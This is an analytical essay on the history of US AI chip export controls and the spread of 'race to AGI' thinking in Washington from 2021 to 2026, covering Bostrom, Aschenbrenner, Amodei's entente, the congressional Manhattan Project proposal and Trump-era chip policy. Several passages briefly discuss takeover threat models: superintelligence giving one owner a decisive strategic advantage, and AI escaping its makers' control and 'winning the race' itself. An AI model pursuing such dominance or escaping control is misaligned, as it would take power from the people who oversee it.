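Someone can oppose arms races and still support export controls if they believe a large lead makes a race less dangerous. If American laboratories were two years ahead of Chinese ones, they could spend six months testing a dangerous model before release and still be 18 months ahead. If they were only three months ahead, the same delay would put them three months behind, and they would be under great pressure to skip the tests.

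The argument works only if the leader uses some of its lead for safety. A government may instead try to make the lead larger, and Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead has no limit. That goal is close to the single-minded pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy warned against in 2019. Neither Sullivan's speech nor the Bureau's press release contains a plan to use the lead to make AI safer.

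Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best defence of the policy is that it "buys us time", and that America gets no credit if it then wastes that time. He wants to use it to speed up the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, whereas the safety version of the argument supports more caution. He fears a repeat of what happened with the tank, which the British and French invented but the Germans learned to use better.

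Chhabra treats the lead as temporary. He argues that China will learn to make its own chips whatever Washington does, because it decided after the actions against ZTE and Huawei that depending on America was too risky. But he thinks AI may develop transformative abilities within about three years, so denying China chips for even a short period could matter a great deal. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* agrees that the controls gained time but argues that they also encouraged Chinese companies to find ways to do more with less hardware. Flynn's story of the TaihuLight supercomputer had pointed to the same risk before the controls existed.

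The controls also bought less time than the group wanted. Buchanan called his own position "maximalist" and said that Sullivan had to balance it against other concerns, so the group could start a policy but not decide its details alone. In hindsight, Buchanan would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, much earlier, and chosen a better way of measuring chips in 2022. Another option was to ban sales of chipmaking equipment outright instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. According to his interviewer, exports of this equipment to China doubled after the controls.

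### Would similar controls have come anyway?

We can't know whether the US would have adopted similar controls without the White House group, but made-up probabilities can clarify the disagreement. "Similar controls" here means a ban on exporting the best AI chips to anywhere in China, plus limits on exporting the machines that make them. The probabilities are guesses about how likely such controls were, as seen from January 2021.

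We might put the chance of broad chip controls at 75% by the end of 2023 and 95% by the end of 2026 with the group in office, and at 20% and 80% without it. The 20% figure is low because few officials cared about AI before ChatGPT, and both the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo preferred something narrower. The 80% figure is high because Congress was hostile to China, the Huawei measures had supplied a method, and ChatGPT would soon have made AI a major issue anyway.

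These guesses allow a rough estimate of whether the group was a but-for cause, meaning that the controls would not have come without it. In 100 imaginary histories with the group, 75 have controls by the end of 2023. In 20 of those, the controls would have come by then without the group, so it was a but-for cause in the other 55, or 73% of the 75. By the end of 2026, 95 histories have controls, and the group was a but-for cause in only 15 of them, or 16%. This assumes that the group never made controls less likely.

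Somebody who disagrees can change the guesses. The table keeps the chances with the group at 75% and 95% and varies the rest.

| View of Washington without the group | Chance of controls by end of 2023 | Chance of controls by end of 2026 | Chance the group was a but-for cause, 2023 | Chance the group was a but-for cause, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle guess | 20% | 80% | 73% | 16% |
| Hawks were strong and ready | 50% | 90% | 33% | 5% |
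| Nvidia could have blocked a late ban | 5% | 40% | 93% | 58% |

The group matters more for 2023 than for 2026 in every row, but the last row shows that a large effect on timing can become a large effect on the outcome. Nvidia was worth about $500 billion when the group was working and $5 trillion by late 2025. A president who tried to impose the first ban in 2025 would have faced a far richer opponent, and Trump did let Nvidia's chief executive talk him into allowing some sales. If the chance to act was closing, acting early may have affected whether the controls were imposed at all, as well as when.

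Even in the first two rows, the delay could be important. If the controls had arrived in 2025 instead of 2022, Chinese companies would have had three more years to buy the best American chips. That difference should matter both to people who defend the controls because they slow China down and to critics who think the controls provoked China.

These numbers are for the group, and the AI risk community's are lower. Buchanan was studying AI before CSET existed, Chhabra had his own reasons to confront China, and some of the five might have reached the White House without Open Philanthropy's money. If there was an even chance that a similar group would have formed anyway, then on the middle guess, the chance that the community was a but-for cause of the controls falls to 37% for 2023 and 8% for 2026.

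## How the idea of a race to AGI reached officials, 2023 to January 2025

The officials behind the October 2022 controls wanted the largest possible lead over China in chips, but they did not claim that such a lead could end the rivalry. By November 2024 a congressional commission was asking for a national project to build AGI before China did, and one of its members warned that America would otherwise be at a permanent disadvantage. That warning rests on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins for good. AI risk writers had developed this belief years earlier, so they are an obvious possible source, but officials could have come to it in other ways.

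Talk of an AI race is older and vaguer than the idea of a race to AGI. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. By 2019 comparing AI development to an arms race was common enough that Pascal and Hwang (2019) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* to rebut it. But Putin gave no reason why the leader should stay ahead. A country that falls behind in drones or face recognition can usually catch up by buying, copying or stealing the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Anyone who thinks AGI is different has to explain why a country that fell behind could not catch up.

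### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He thought that whether AI could give anyone such a lead depended on how quickly it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If the climb takes 20 years, the lead hardly matters, because rivals have time to copy, spy and hire. If it takes one month, the leader finishes five months before its rival starts, and may be able to stop the rival from starting. Between these extremes, the leader can extend its lead by using its AI to speed up research. If research goes ten times as fast, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace.

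Bostrom argued for collaboration and for sharing the benefits widely, and did not conclude that America should hurry. He feared that competing projects would skimp on safety, and he thought the AI itself might win the race if its makers failed to control it. He also discussed 1945 to 1949, when America alone had atomic bombs but did not use them to take over the world. An official who accepts Bostrom's reasoning about speed could decide either that governments must prevent a race or that America must win it.

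Some critics reject the idea that the AI race has a finish line. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that the space race had a clear goal, planting a flag on the Moon, while AI has no such end point. That seems right for most uses of AI, but it is a weaker reply to Bostrom, whose argument requires only that a lead grow faster than rivals can close it.

### Aschenbrenner's case for mobilisation

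Leopold Aschenbrenner called for the national effort that Bostrom had described as a possibility. He had worked for the FTX Future Fund, an effective altruist grant-maker, and then for an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about its security, according to a course page from Aalborg University. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) mentioned his roots in effective altruism. His ties to the AI risk community are much clearer than most people's in this history.

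He published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. A reader's condensed version, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, sets out its forecasts, and the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" draws the conclusions about China. Together they make this argument:

1. More compute and better algorithms will produce AGI by about 2027, in the sense of AI that can do any job a person can do remotely.
2. Companies will put AGI to work on AI research, and AI vastly smarter than people will follow about a year later.
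3. This superintelligence will speed up all of science and technology so much that its owner gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. China can compete, partly by stealing American algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.
5. A dictatorship that won could entrench itself and threaten the survival of free countries.
6. A comfortable lead would also give America time to make superintelligence safe.

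Aschenbrenner concluded that American laboratories had to secure their secrets immediately and that the government would have to take charge. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because "no startup can handle superintelligence" (abstract published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024).

Aschenbrenner illustrated the military claim with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition routed Iraq's large army with the help of technology perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead. If superintelligence achieves decades of progress in a few years, a lead of a year or two could give a similarly lopsided advantage. But China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, and Iraq had none. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might overcome even a nuclear deterrent. His argument depends on this, because otherwise China could fall far behind and still be safe from domination.

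The sixth premise, about buying time, is an argument that some supporters of the chip controls had already made. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. By autumn 2024 he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which could presumably attract clients more easily if they believed AGI was close.

### Amodei's entente

In October 2024 Dario Amodei made a gentler version of the case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 and would not inherently favour democracy, since it would help censors and secret police as readily as anyone else. He therefore argued that democracies had to make sure they had the upper hand when it arrived.

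Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chains, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer to share AI's benefits with any country that supported it, until the holdouts were better off accepting its terms. In the best case, he wrote, the result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies turned a temporary lead into a lasting one.

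Amodei did not ask for a government takeover, and his plan gives countries outside the coalition something to gain. But the plan still depends on Bostrom's idea that a short lead can become a lasting one. If it can't, the coalition would have to stay ahead indefinitely, and each round of restrictions would give China another reason to stop relying on American technology.

The essay gave a new purpose to an existing policy. Washington had already been denying chips to China for two years, so the essay cannot have caused that. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, observed that month that the strategy was gaining support among national security officials, AI safety researchers and technologists, and that RAND also called it an "entente". So by the end of 2024 RAND, at least, was discussing a strategy that combined AI safety with American primacy.

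### The Commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it, published its annual report. Its main recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The wording appears in the report's chapter on AI and other new technologies, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024).

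The Commission suggested that Congress let the government sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also suggested that the defence secretary give items needed for AI a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of almost all of a supplier's other orders. Together, these steps would have sped up US AI development far more than anything Biden had done.

The chapter's evidence shows a technology rivalry in which America was mostly ahead. The Commission found that the United States and its partners led in advanced chips, and the United States led in total computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. The chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba had said that Chinese AI companies were at least two years behind their American peers. However, some analysts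 thought that two Chinese models had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures by June 2024. These are reasons to compete, but the Commission did not show that China was trying to build AGI, or explain why the first country to build it would keep its lead.

Michael Kuiken seems to have been the member who proposed the project. In a February 2025 interview, Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI*, he recalled telling his colleagues "when I put this idea on the table" that they should assume China might surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. This is an argument for acting without evidence. That may be prudent if the stakes are high enough, but no finding about China's actual plans could count against the argument.

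Kuiken also came closest to stating the belief that the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage permanently. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he told a hearing the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got to AGI first. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He accepted that there were risks, but treated them as something to deal with on the way to AGI.

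Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, made a bolder claim. "China is racing towards AGI," he told the Reuters reporters Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*. His views predated *Situational Awareness*. At a hearing that February, published as USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), he had argued that China has four times America's population, so if it merely matched American technology and productivity, it could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military. This argument did not depend on AGI or an intelligence explosion. "Parity means the West is losing," he said, and he wanted "technology dominance" instead.

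### Lovely's critique

The journalist Garrison Lovely responded in Obsolete on the day the report came out with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that America race to build it. He wrote that nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim, yet Reuters had printed it unchallenged in a short article that far more people would read.

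Lovely also examined China's 2017 AI plan, which aimed for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030. He compared this target with current market forecasts and judged that it described ordinary industrial growth, nothing like the upheaval AGI would imply. He likened the Commission's alarm to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four and the United States had dozens.

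Some of the errors he found were embarrassing. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as a "closed model". It defined AGI as AI that is as good as or better than people in every field and also surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition was inconsistent about whether a system that only equalled people would qualify, so Congress would have had no way of telling when the project had succeeded.

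Lovely's best point is that the commission published no proof of a Chinese AGI project. It had a year, a staff and a reason to look, so it would surely have published proof if it had found any. His other points are weaker. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and people who confuse the names of AI products can still be right that AGI would matter. "Manufacturing" is also a strong word for what he showed, which is that hawks asserted a race without establishing that there was one.

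The Commission's later work fits his reading better than Helberg's. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, but it describes a Chinese strategy of spreading open AI models through factories and collecting the data they generate. *Two Loops* warns that this strategy could work even if American controls on compute succeed.

### Did the Commission get the idea from Aschenbrenner?

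In *Situational Awareness*, published five months before the Commission's report, Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project and argued that losing the race would be ruinous. Kuiken later asked for such a project and said that losing would mean permanent disadvantage. Many effective altruists assumed a connection. Under *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one commenter wrote that "many important people" had read Aschenbrenner's essay. Another thought that a repost of the essay by Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, might matter more than the Commission's report, because Donald Trump cares so much about personal loyalty.

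But these are resemblances and guesses, since Kuiken named no source for his idea in the published interview. He said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which suggests that he was listening to AI companies, though many of them had taken the idea from AI risk writers. He had been national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, who held private forums on AI in 2023 for company heads, researchers and critics. Kuiken could have heard the argument there, read it in Aschenbrenner's essay, or thought of it himself.

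The comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't show that the idea came from AI safety advocates either. Sam Altman used it in his 2017 pitch to intelligence officials. Alexandr Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, where the original project built the bomb, said in CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* that people had made the comparison in many of his meetings in Washington that week. Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AGI could arrive as soon as 2025 to 2027, so officials could hear that AGI was close without reading effective altruists.

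The witness list from the February hearing suggests a different kind of influence, since five of the nine witnesses came from CSET, RAND or CNAS, all of which had received money from Open Philanthropy. MichaelDickens found only the two CSET entries. But the hearing took place before *Situational Awareness* was published, and its panels covered Chinese technology products, military AI, quantum computing and commercial progress.

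In the Commission's pages on AI and Chinese innovation, researchers linked to CSET mostly play down Chinese strength. Ngor Luong and two colleagues found that most Chinese state investment funds fall short of their ambitions. CSET analysed a Huawei AI chip and concluded that it improved on an earlier version by less than advertised. Helen Toner and two co-authors had warned against being impressed by the size of a Chinese model. So the clearest documented contribution from safety-linked researchers was evidence that weakens the case for a crash programme. The Commission also consulted experts who are not named in the chapter, and notes from those conversations would be better evidence than any comparison of phrases.

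Its proposal did change what people argued about. By April 2025 Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's former chief digital and AI officer, were debating which past project a national AGI project should follow. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they preferred the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project because Apollo had involved more of society. They took it for granted that America should lead in AGI.

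### What Biden's officials believed

Kuiken and Helberg could only advise. The people with power over export rules worked in the White House, and some of them described their thinking to journalists as they left.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published two days before Trump's inauguration, reported that every private conversation with Biden's top officials had come back to China, and that every move was meant to keep China from winning in AI. It added, "Nothing else matters, they basically said." This is the reporters' paraphrase of several unnamed officials, so it shows how strongly they felt about the race, but not whether they thought the winner would keep its advantage.

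In the same article, Jake Sullivan warned on the record that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. He also said "I personally am not an AI doomer," and he wanted Trump to seek a global framework for AI with Xi Jinping. Five days earlier, when a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to American security, he named the speed at which AI would transform the world rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

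Sullivan explained his views at greater length that summer in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. While in office, he had met the heads of all the leading AI laboratories, as well as investors, academics and technologists who doubted that AI would advance so fast. Demonstrations of language models early in his time as national security adviser "definitely made an impression". He thought the government had to plan for the possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years, but he would not predict it.

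This influence is documented, and much of it came through AI companies. The interviewer had asked about demonstrations that AI safety advocates give to officials, such as a chatbot helping someone make a bioweapon. Sullivan did not make clear who gave the ones he saw. He also said he had shared *AI 2027* "extremely broadly". But that detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI rapidly improves itself, appeared in April 2025, after Sullivan had left office.

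On the crucial premise he was unconvinced. He said he had "a hard time wrapping my head around" abstractions such as AI improving itself until it became a nation of geniuses in a data centre, an image very close to one in Amodei's essay. So he had met the argument for a permanent win in some form and had not adopted it. When the interviewer asked why Americans should worry about China at all, he gave four examples:

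- subsidised Chinese exports that could hollow out American industry;
- Beijing's pressure on the National Basketball Association in 2019, after a team manager supported protesters in Hong Kong;
- Chinese malware in American water, power and pipeline systems;
- the largest peacetime military build-up in history, as he described it.

Any China hawk could have given that list. AI came into it as something that would make an already threatening rival more powerful.

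According to Tina Nguyen, who interviewed Sullivan for The Verge, he held an exercise in the White House Situation Room in 2022 about an AI race with China, and it touched on the possibility of AGI. If officials were already considering such a race in 2022, *Situational Awareness* cannot have introduced them to the idea in 2024. The White House group around Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, which had ties to CSET, is a more likely source.

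### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, the day Sullivan named AI as the greatest threat, the Commerce Department announced a rule on the "diffusion" of AI that extended the chip controls to nearly the whole world. The United States and 18 close allies could still buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Most other countries could import only a limited number, with exceptions for approved data centre companies, and China stayed cut off. The rule also introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those with unpublished weights that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train.

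This rule would have appealed to believers in the race to AGI. It treated model weights as something close to a weapons design, as Aschenbrenner had urged, and it kept most of the world's computing power with America and its friends, much as Amodei's entente would have. The rule took its threshold for models from Biden's 2023 order on safe AI. People in and around the AI risk community had done much to develop the idea of measuring a model's danger by the compute used to train it.

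Yet gaps in the existing controls also offered a plainer explanation for the limits on chips. The Commission's chapter lists ways Chinese companies were getting around those controls. iFlytek, a voice recognition company on Washington's blacklist, was renting Nvidia chips it could not buy. An Australian firm had set up a cloud service partly for Chinese customers. Export law did not clearly cover such rentals, because no chip crossed a border. Officials who wanted only to make the 2022 controls work had a reason to close these gaps, as Washington had done with Huawei.

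Sullivan has given another reason for limiting chip sales abroad. Discussing Trump's later deals in the Gulf, he told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted the world to run on American chips, but did not want America to depend on the Middle East for compute as it once had for oil. He also wanted the most advanced training runs kept in the United States. The first two aims would make sense even if AGI were impossible. Keeping training at home, like the licences for model weights, makes more sense to someone who expects a few models to be extraordinarily powerful.

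The rule therefore resembles the AGI strategies most closely in its treatment of models. This resemblance is modest evidence that ideas from the AI risk community affected the rule's content. But no official has said publicly that *Situational Awareness* or the entente essay prompted the rule, and the White House group had held similar views about compute since 2021.

### Objections from inside the community

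Many people who feared AI catastrophe had already argued against racing. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, published *AI Is Not an Arms Race* in TIME in May 2023. In a classic arms race, each side is better off arming whatever the other does. Grace argued that AI may be different, because someone who rushes may destroy themselves too. She compared it to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone might get there by walking carefully, but one person who sprints could drown them all.

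Some made-up numbers show what this disagreement turns on. Say that a safe American win is worth 100 to America, a safe Chinese win is worth 80, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. A winner who hurried has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one who went carefully has a 10% chance. If only one country hurries, it wins, and otherwise each has an even chance. America can then expect the following:

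| | China goes carefully | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **America goes carefully** | 81 | 56 |
| **America hurries** | 70 | 63 |

America does best to match China's approach, whether China is careful or hurries. The outcome then depends on trust. The missing evidence in the Commission's report matters so much because a false report that China is racing could itself push America into a race that neither country wanted.

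But if a safe Chinese win is worth only 30, America should hurry whatever China does. Hurrying raises its expected payoff from about 59 to 70 if China is careful, and from 21 to about 46 if China hurries. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both thought that a win by a dictatorship would be terrible, so their conclusion follows more easily from their view of China than from their beliefs about AI safety. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe well above 30% would reach Grace's conclusion even with a low opinion of China's government.

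Tegmark published *The AGI Entente Delusion* within days of Amodei's essay, and argued that the entente strategy was against America's own interests. The strategy assumed that the winner of the race would control what it had built, but Tegmark said nobody knew how to control AI far smarter than people, so the winner would be the first to lose control. He wanted each country to set safety standards for its own companies and to develop powerful but controllable tools. He thought neither America nor China would have to trust the other to do this, because neither government wants its own companies to build something that could overthrow it.

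Others criticized Aschenbrenner's language. Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024, used securitization theory to argue that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes it harder to cooperate against the shared danger. Critics on the same site warned that Aschenbrenner's essay could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If influential Americans describe AGI as a weapon that will let them dominate China, Chinese officials have a reason to want it too, and their efforts will then seem to prove the Americans right. The critics also doubted that a lead in AI would bring lasting supremacy, since other countries tend to unite against a power that seeks it.

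In a comment that Lovely reprinted under his article, the writer Gwern Branwen asked what America would do if it reached AGI a year before China. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten war, share the technology or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Branwen argued that there was little point in winning unless America was willing to do something drastic in that year. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both had an answer. They imagined offering rivals a share of the benefits from a position of strength, though this works only if the rivals believe the offer and accept a junior role.

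Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, doubted in 2025 that racing would produce a lead. He told a Lawfare podcast that neither country could count on being far ahead of the other. For years, some people in the community had also avoided talking to the government about AGI. A speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to AI researchers and policy people, recalled that many had considered the idea of AGI dangerous information that could speed up the risks they feared.

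Tegmark later described a growing split in the AI safety community between people who wanted to stop the race to superintelligence and people who thought the race was inevitable and their own side should win it safely. Only the second group offered Washington officials a reason to race, and its message fit much more easily with what those officials already thought about China.

### Would ChatGPT have been enough?

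Defenders of the community reply that officials would have reached the same conclusion without these essays. A commenter in the forum discussion of the Commission's proposal argued that the "imminent and powerful" part of the message becomes "kind of obvious as it starts happening". ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later. Anyone could try them, and OpenAI, which made both, said openly that it was aiming for AGI.

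Sullivan's testimony supports this up to a point. Seeing language models work impressed him more than a description of them could, and he came to take AGI seriously after talking to the people building it. But he did not conclude that the first country to reach it would win permanently. Good chatbots can persuade an official that AI will be important, but believing in a permanent victory also requires an argument about what happens after AGI. The best-known arguments of that kind came from Bostrom and his readers.

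A hawk might make a cruder argument. American defence planners have prized being first with a new weapon since 1945, and Helberg argues for "dominance" from population and productivity, without relying on Bostrom. It seems likely that someone in Washington would have proposed a national AGI project within a few years of ChatGPT, whatever AI risk writers had done. Those writers probably hastened the proposal and gave it a better argument than the one the Commission published.

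The reply also ignores ChatGPT's connection to the AI risk community. Sam Altman praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in early 2015 as the best thing he had seen on the subject, and he helped found OpenAI that December, partly out of concern about who would build advanced AI and how safely. Without the community, the product that drew Washington's attention to AI might have come later, or from a company that did not talk about AGI.

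## What happened once the Biden team left, 2025 and 2026

Estimating what Washington would have done without the AI risk community takes a lot of guessing, but the change of government in January 2025 provides something closer to a test. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and their colleagues left office with President Biden, and their replacements distrusted the movement that had funded the creation of CSET.

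The Biden team's departure was a rough natural experiment because it removed a suspected cause of the race. If the AI risk community had been sustaining the race posture, that posture should have weakened in 2025 and 2026. The policy of denying technology to China should have weakened most, because the community had its closest ties to it. Gregory Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on AI were the two most influential outside institutions working on that policy.

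### Louder talk of a race

The rhetoric about racing China did not weaken under the Trump administration, which published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 with the tagline "Winning the Race" on the cover, as Phenomenal World noted. David Sacks signed the introduction with Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. They wanted American chips, models and applications to become "the gold standard for AI worldwide". None of the three came from the AI risk community. According to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), the calls to beat China came largely from the AI industry, which had direct access to the White House through Sacks.

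In January 2026 Trump said America was leading China "by a lot" in AI. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated this half true, because America had far more and better chips but experts thought Chinese models were only a few months behind. In July Trump promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead, and the Washington Examiner quoted the phrase with approval in an opinion piece, *Trump sees the China threat* (2026).

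By September 2026 Trump was talking about the race even when some industry leaders wanted to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei said that AI companies should slow development so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and thought that winning would help address the risks.

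On 29 September Trump told a White House audience that there would be no second place, according to *特朗普：美中两国正在人工智能领域争夺领导地位* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. So the rhetoric continued without AI risk advocates in the White House, and Trump used it to reject what they were asking for. The September exchange is also evidence against a simple version of the industry account, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for a slower pace and Trump still wanted to race.

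### Sacks's idea of winning

Sacks and the Biden officials all wanted America to win, but they defined winning differently. Buchanan's group cared most about which country could train the most capable AI. That training required advanced chips, which were scarce, so every chip sold to China helped a rival. For Sacks, the winner was the country whose technology the rest of the world used.

The administration calls this technology the American AI "stack", meaning the chips, data storage and models on which other countries would build their own services. Customers who build on it will find it costly to switch. Each sale also brings in revenue and takes business away from Huawei. Chris Lehane of OpenAI made a similar point in March 2025, in a remark quoted by Axios: "Whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world."

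If the race is about market share rather than training, the case for denying chips reverses. An exported chip becomes a gain for the exporting country instead of a loss, and refusing the sale gives a competitor an opening.

Sacks first applied the idea to countries other than China. In May 2025 he posted that America had to drop the diffusion rule, Biden's worldwide limit on chip sales, to win the race, but that he supported aggressive steps against smuggling to China. Others made a similar argument for selling to China itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had been telling Trump that China would depend on American chips if it could buy them and develop its own if it could not.

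Which view makes more sense depends largely on how quickly AI will transform the world. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage within two or three years has good reason to hold on to the chips and little reason to care who will have the most customers in 2035. But if AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, being the main supplier may matter more than a few months' lead in training. Sacks's view therefore fits best with doubt that AI will quickly give one side a decisive advantage, the premise that Nick Bostrom's readers had brought to Washington.

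Khan and Flynn had already argued at CSET in 2020 for keeping China dependent on imported chips, but only alongside a ban on exporting the most important chipmaking machines, because China would not stay dependent for long if it could make the chips itself.

Trump's officials disagreed about how many advanced chips China could make. In June 2025 Lutnick told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 that year, far fewer than it needed. Sacks criticised Biden's rules for relying on the assumption that China could not make enough chips to export. If Lutnick was right, withholding American chips would hurt China, and there was little danger of Huawei taking over the world market soon. If Sacks was right, that danger was real, but it would also be hard to make China dependent on American chips.

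Michael Horowitz, who worked on the diffusion rule at Biden's Pentagon, acknowledged a trade-off. He told The Wire China that the more American technology there is abroad, the more of it is likely to reach China, but that tighter limits could leave markets for Chinese companies to fill.

### Chip controls became negotiable

Five days after Sacks's post, the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the diffusion rule. Its decisions about sales to China itself were less consistent.

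Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within Biden's export limits. It is weaker than the company's best products but very useful for inference, running a model after training. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, which made its policy stricter than Biden's, but three months later told Nvidia that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the president in person. In August the administration agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

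Trump defended the decision by calling the H20 "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that his language resembled Nvidia's private talking points. An anonymous official made the better argument that the administration now required a licence for a chip Biden had left uncontrolled. Biden's former officials replied that they would have eventually banned it.

The administration also used export controls to bargain with China. In May 2025 it restricted sales of chip design software to China in retaliation for Beijing suspending exports of rare earths, metals used in many magnets and electronics. It lifted the restrictions in July after China agreed to resume some of those exports. Matt Axelrod, who enforced export rules under Biden, pointed out that Washington had always denied using the controls for economic leverage.

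Dean Ball, a lead writer of the AI Action Plan, said after he left the government that the military justification for the controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thought the real aim was economic competition. Ball was not in office when the controls were written, so his account is better evidence of how Trump's officials understood them than of why the Biden team wrote them.

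The administration tightened some controls even as it loosened others. In the Action Plan, it kept the existing controls and recommended new ones on the components of chipmaking machines. On 29 August 2025 it issued a rule that would require Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to ship equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries. For a while, American policy was moving towards what Khan and Flynn had proposed in 2020, with stricter controls on machines and looser ones on chips, though probably nobody planned it.

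Khan himself no longer wanted that. In August 2025 Trump suggested that he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its next-generation B300 chip with 30% to 50% less performance. Lennart Heim of RAND told The Wire China that a B300 with half its performance would still beat the H100, Nvidia's best chip when Biden imposed the controls. A buyer could also use two chips to make up for the missing half. Khan said that selling unlimited numbers of the weakened chips would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

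Later in 2025 the administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, an older but still powerful chip, in exchange for a 25% tariff. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Huang had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips was good for national security. This is much better evidence of influence than most of what critics cite against either the industry or the AI risk community, because Huang made a specific argument to the people in charge, who then adopted the policy he wanted and repeated his reasons for it.

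### The spy scandal and the rules of November 2026

Smuggling and espionage did more than fears about AGI to push policy back towards stricter controls in 2026. In May, in August and on 5 November, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Six unnamed sources told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had stalled each time. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick about it.

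The November meeting took place during a scandal. US intelligence suspected an employee of one of the companies, Megaspeed, of being a Chinese agent, and she had a relationship with Huang. Bessent, Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wanted to act, while Lutnick warned of a trade war. Trump called Musk, who sided with the majority. Musk has warned about AI for years, but the others were ordinary Republican cabinet members with no ties to the AI risk community.

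On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need licences for such chips if the data centres provide Chinese companies with significant computing power. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI had pointed out this loophole in the controls two years earlier.

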